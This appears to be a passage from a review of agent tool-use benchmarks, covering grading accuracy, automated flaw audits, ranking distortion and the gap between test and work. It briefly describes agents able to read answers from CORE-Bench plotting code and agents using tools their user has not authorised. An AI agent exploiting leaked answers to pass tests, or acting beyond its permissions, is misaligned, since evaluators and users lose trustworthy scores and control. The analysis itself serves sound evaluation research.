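If the agents' true scores on LiveMCPBench also had a standard deviation of 5.4 points, reliability would be 50%, and a true correlation of 0.7 with work outcomes would appear as about 0.5. Averaging several runs of each agent would bring the observed correlation much of the way back to 0.7.

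Because manual audits are slow, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to search records of agents' attempts for four kinds of flaw: answers left where the agent can find them, broken tools, tasks open to guessing, and unstated format requirements. People then confirmed problems in several widely used benchmarks. In some tasks of CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, the agent could read the answer in the plotting code without running the analysis. In another task, the expected answer was "blue", and "light blue" was marked wrong.

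The automatic search's F1 score against human labels was as high as 0.74 for tasks open to guessing, but only 0.27 or 0.14 for broken tools, depending on the model. Some false alarms came from flagging software that a benchmark had deliberately left uninstalled. Broken tools are a major problem on ToolBench, and the search would probably be least dependable at finding them.

Finding no flaws in a few records is also weak evidence that a benchmark is sound. Suppose 5% of records contain a flaw and a reviewer notices 80% of the flaws. The chance of reading 75 records and finding no flaws is (1 − 0.05 × 0.8)⁷⁵, or 4.7%. Mohl and colleagues therefore recommend at least 75 records for human reviewers, and about 120 for an automatic search that detects half the flaws.

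### When grading errors change a ranking

How an error rate of 18.5% affects rankings depends on how the errors are spread across agents. Even rare errors can change the order if they benefit one agent more than another, but if they affect all agents about equally, the scores move together and the order stays the same. Vaghasiya and colleagues audited only one model per benchmark, so we can't tell from their four error rates whether the errors affected agents equally.

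In Gurram's study, average accuracy fell from 46.8% to 27.5% when the full check relied on the recorded solutions, many of which contradict the request. These errors hurt every model, so the ranking of the seven models hardly changed, and 20 of the 21 pairs kept their order (tau = 0.90).

By contrast, the ranking from the word match described earlier had a tau of only 0.14 with the full check. It put 12 of the 21 pairs in the same order, barely more than expected by chance. The word match accepts many invented answers, and some models invent far more than others.

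Even a grader that is usually right can distort a comparison. Vaghasiya and colleagues' own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, agreed with people on 95.5% of 420 attempts, but all 19 errors were failures of attempts that people accepted, and they fell unevenly. These are the numbers of tasks passed out of 70:

| Model | Official result | People's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 66 |
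| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 41 |

Sonnet 4.6 leads GPT-4o mini by eight tasks in the official scoring but by two when people judge the results, and its lead over MiniMax-M3 disappears under human judgment. Llama 3.1 8B comes last by a wide margin in both. Large gaps can still show up when a grader is moderately inaccurate, but the small gaps between leading agents often don't.

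Rankings of top systems are especially prone to error for this reason. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used software repair benchmark, which found that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were incorrect because faulty repairs had passed its tests.

### The practical case for the scores

A tool-use score can show that an agent lacks a basic skill, even if it can't rank good agents. GPT-3 got 0.5% of API-Bank's calls right with the tools described in the prompt, which was enough to rule it out without a study of workplace outcomes. A developer should still read some of the failed attempts before rejecting an agent, since a low score may reflect a format error or missing documentation that is easy to fix.

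High scores are less informative about real work because most of it combines several skills. Albayaydh and colleagues found credible progress in choosing tools for a single request, but success on separate steps doesn't reliably lead to success on the whole task. In a 2024 travel-planning test they discuss, GPT-4 produced a complete valid plan only 0.6% of the time, though it met individual requirements far more often. In 2026, EmailBench found a similar gap between successful calls and finished tasks.

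Benchmarks also let developers change one thing at a time, which is difficult in a live service where the requests, users and tools all vary. The ToolGate paper removed the method's two checks separately and then together, with these results for GPT-5.2:

| Version | ToolBench I3 pass rate | Average on MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 91.8% | 57.0% |
| No check before the call | 86.4% | 52.5% |
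| No check of the result | 79.2% | 46.2% |
| Neither check | 62.5% | 37.6% |

The order is the same on both benchmarks, and checking results helped more than checking calls in advance. For example, checking results lets the agent notice when a service reports success but returns nothing. Some of the MCP-Universe rates behind these averages don't correspond to a whole number of solved tasks, so the order is more reliable than the exact differences. A developer could use a finding like this to decide what to try first in a real product.

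Automatic scoring also takes less time than expert review. Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts spent 89 hours reviewing 496 attempts, or about 11 minutes each. At that pace, reviewing one agent's attempts at ToolBench's 1,100 requests would take almost 200 hours. Ordinary code can score API-Bank after every change to a model or its program, so developers can practically use it as a regression test to check whether an update has broken something that used to work.

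### How the tests differ from work

One difference between ToolBench and real work is in the requests. ChatGPT wrote ToolBench's requests to fit tools it had been shown, whereas people at work often leave out details or refer to things a colleague would know. The indirect requests in TRAJECT-Bench and the simulated customers in τ-bench partly address this problem, but researchers or language models still invented them. Epoch's tasks come from work its staff do, but grading them takes much more effort.

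An agent at work also has to respect permissions. It acts through someone's account and may be technically able to do things that person hasn't authorised. ToolBench's pass rules don't penalise an agent for using a tool it shouldn't have used. The company policy in τ-bench and the evidence checks in SafeActBench address part of this problem, but neither can cover every rule or exception in a particular company.

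Most scores also count all failures equally. Suppose one agent completes 900 of 1,000 refund requests and passes the other 100 to an employee, at a cost of $5 each. Another completes 950, passes 45 to an employee and sends five refunds of $300 to the wrong customers. The second agent has the higher success rate, but its failures cost $1,725 if the company can't recover the money, compared with $500 for the first. The reliability framework of Rabanser and colleagues measures the severity of rule violations separately for this reason, but a company has to supply its own cost figures.

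The quality of the tools is harder to reproduce in a benchmark. Live services can fail for one agent and not another, while simulated ones can leave out outages that agents will meet in real use. MCP-Universe uses live services and updates the expected answers as the data changes, but a server can still be down for only one of the agents. Researchers can avoid that problem by adding known faults to working tools, but they have to guess which faults are common in practice.

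Newer benchmarks have made more progress on the accuracy of grading. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), which disturbs different stages of a tool call, includes a human check of 140 records. People agreed with its scorer 89.5% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded and 81.4% on the main cause of an error. The check gives readers an estimate of how often the scorer is wrong, which many older benchmarks lack, but it doesn't show that the tasks resemble real work.

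A newer benchmark design doesn't remove the incentive to train models for the test. Hong and colleagues give this incentive as one reason benchmark scores exceed results at work. Lynx, for example, was trained on data much like API-Bank's test set, and ToolLLaMA on data much like ToolBench's. Their scores are fair evidence of what the training achieved, but a model trained this way will probably score higher on the test than its performance on unfamiliar requests would justify.
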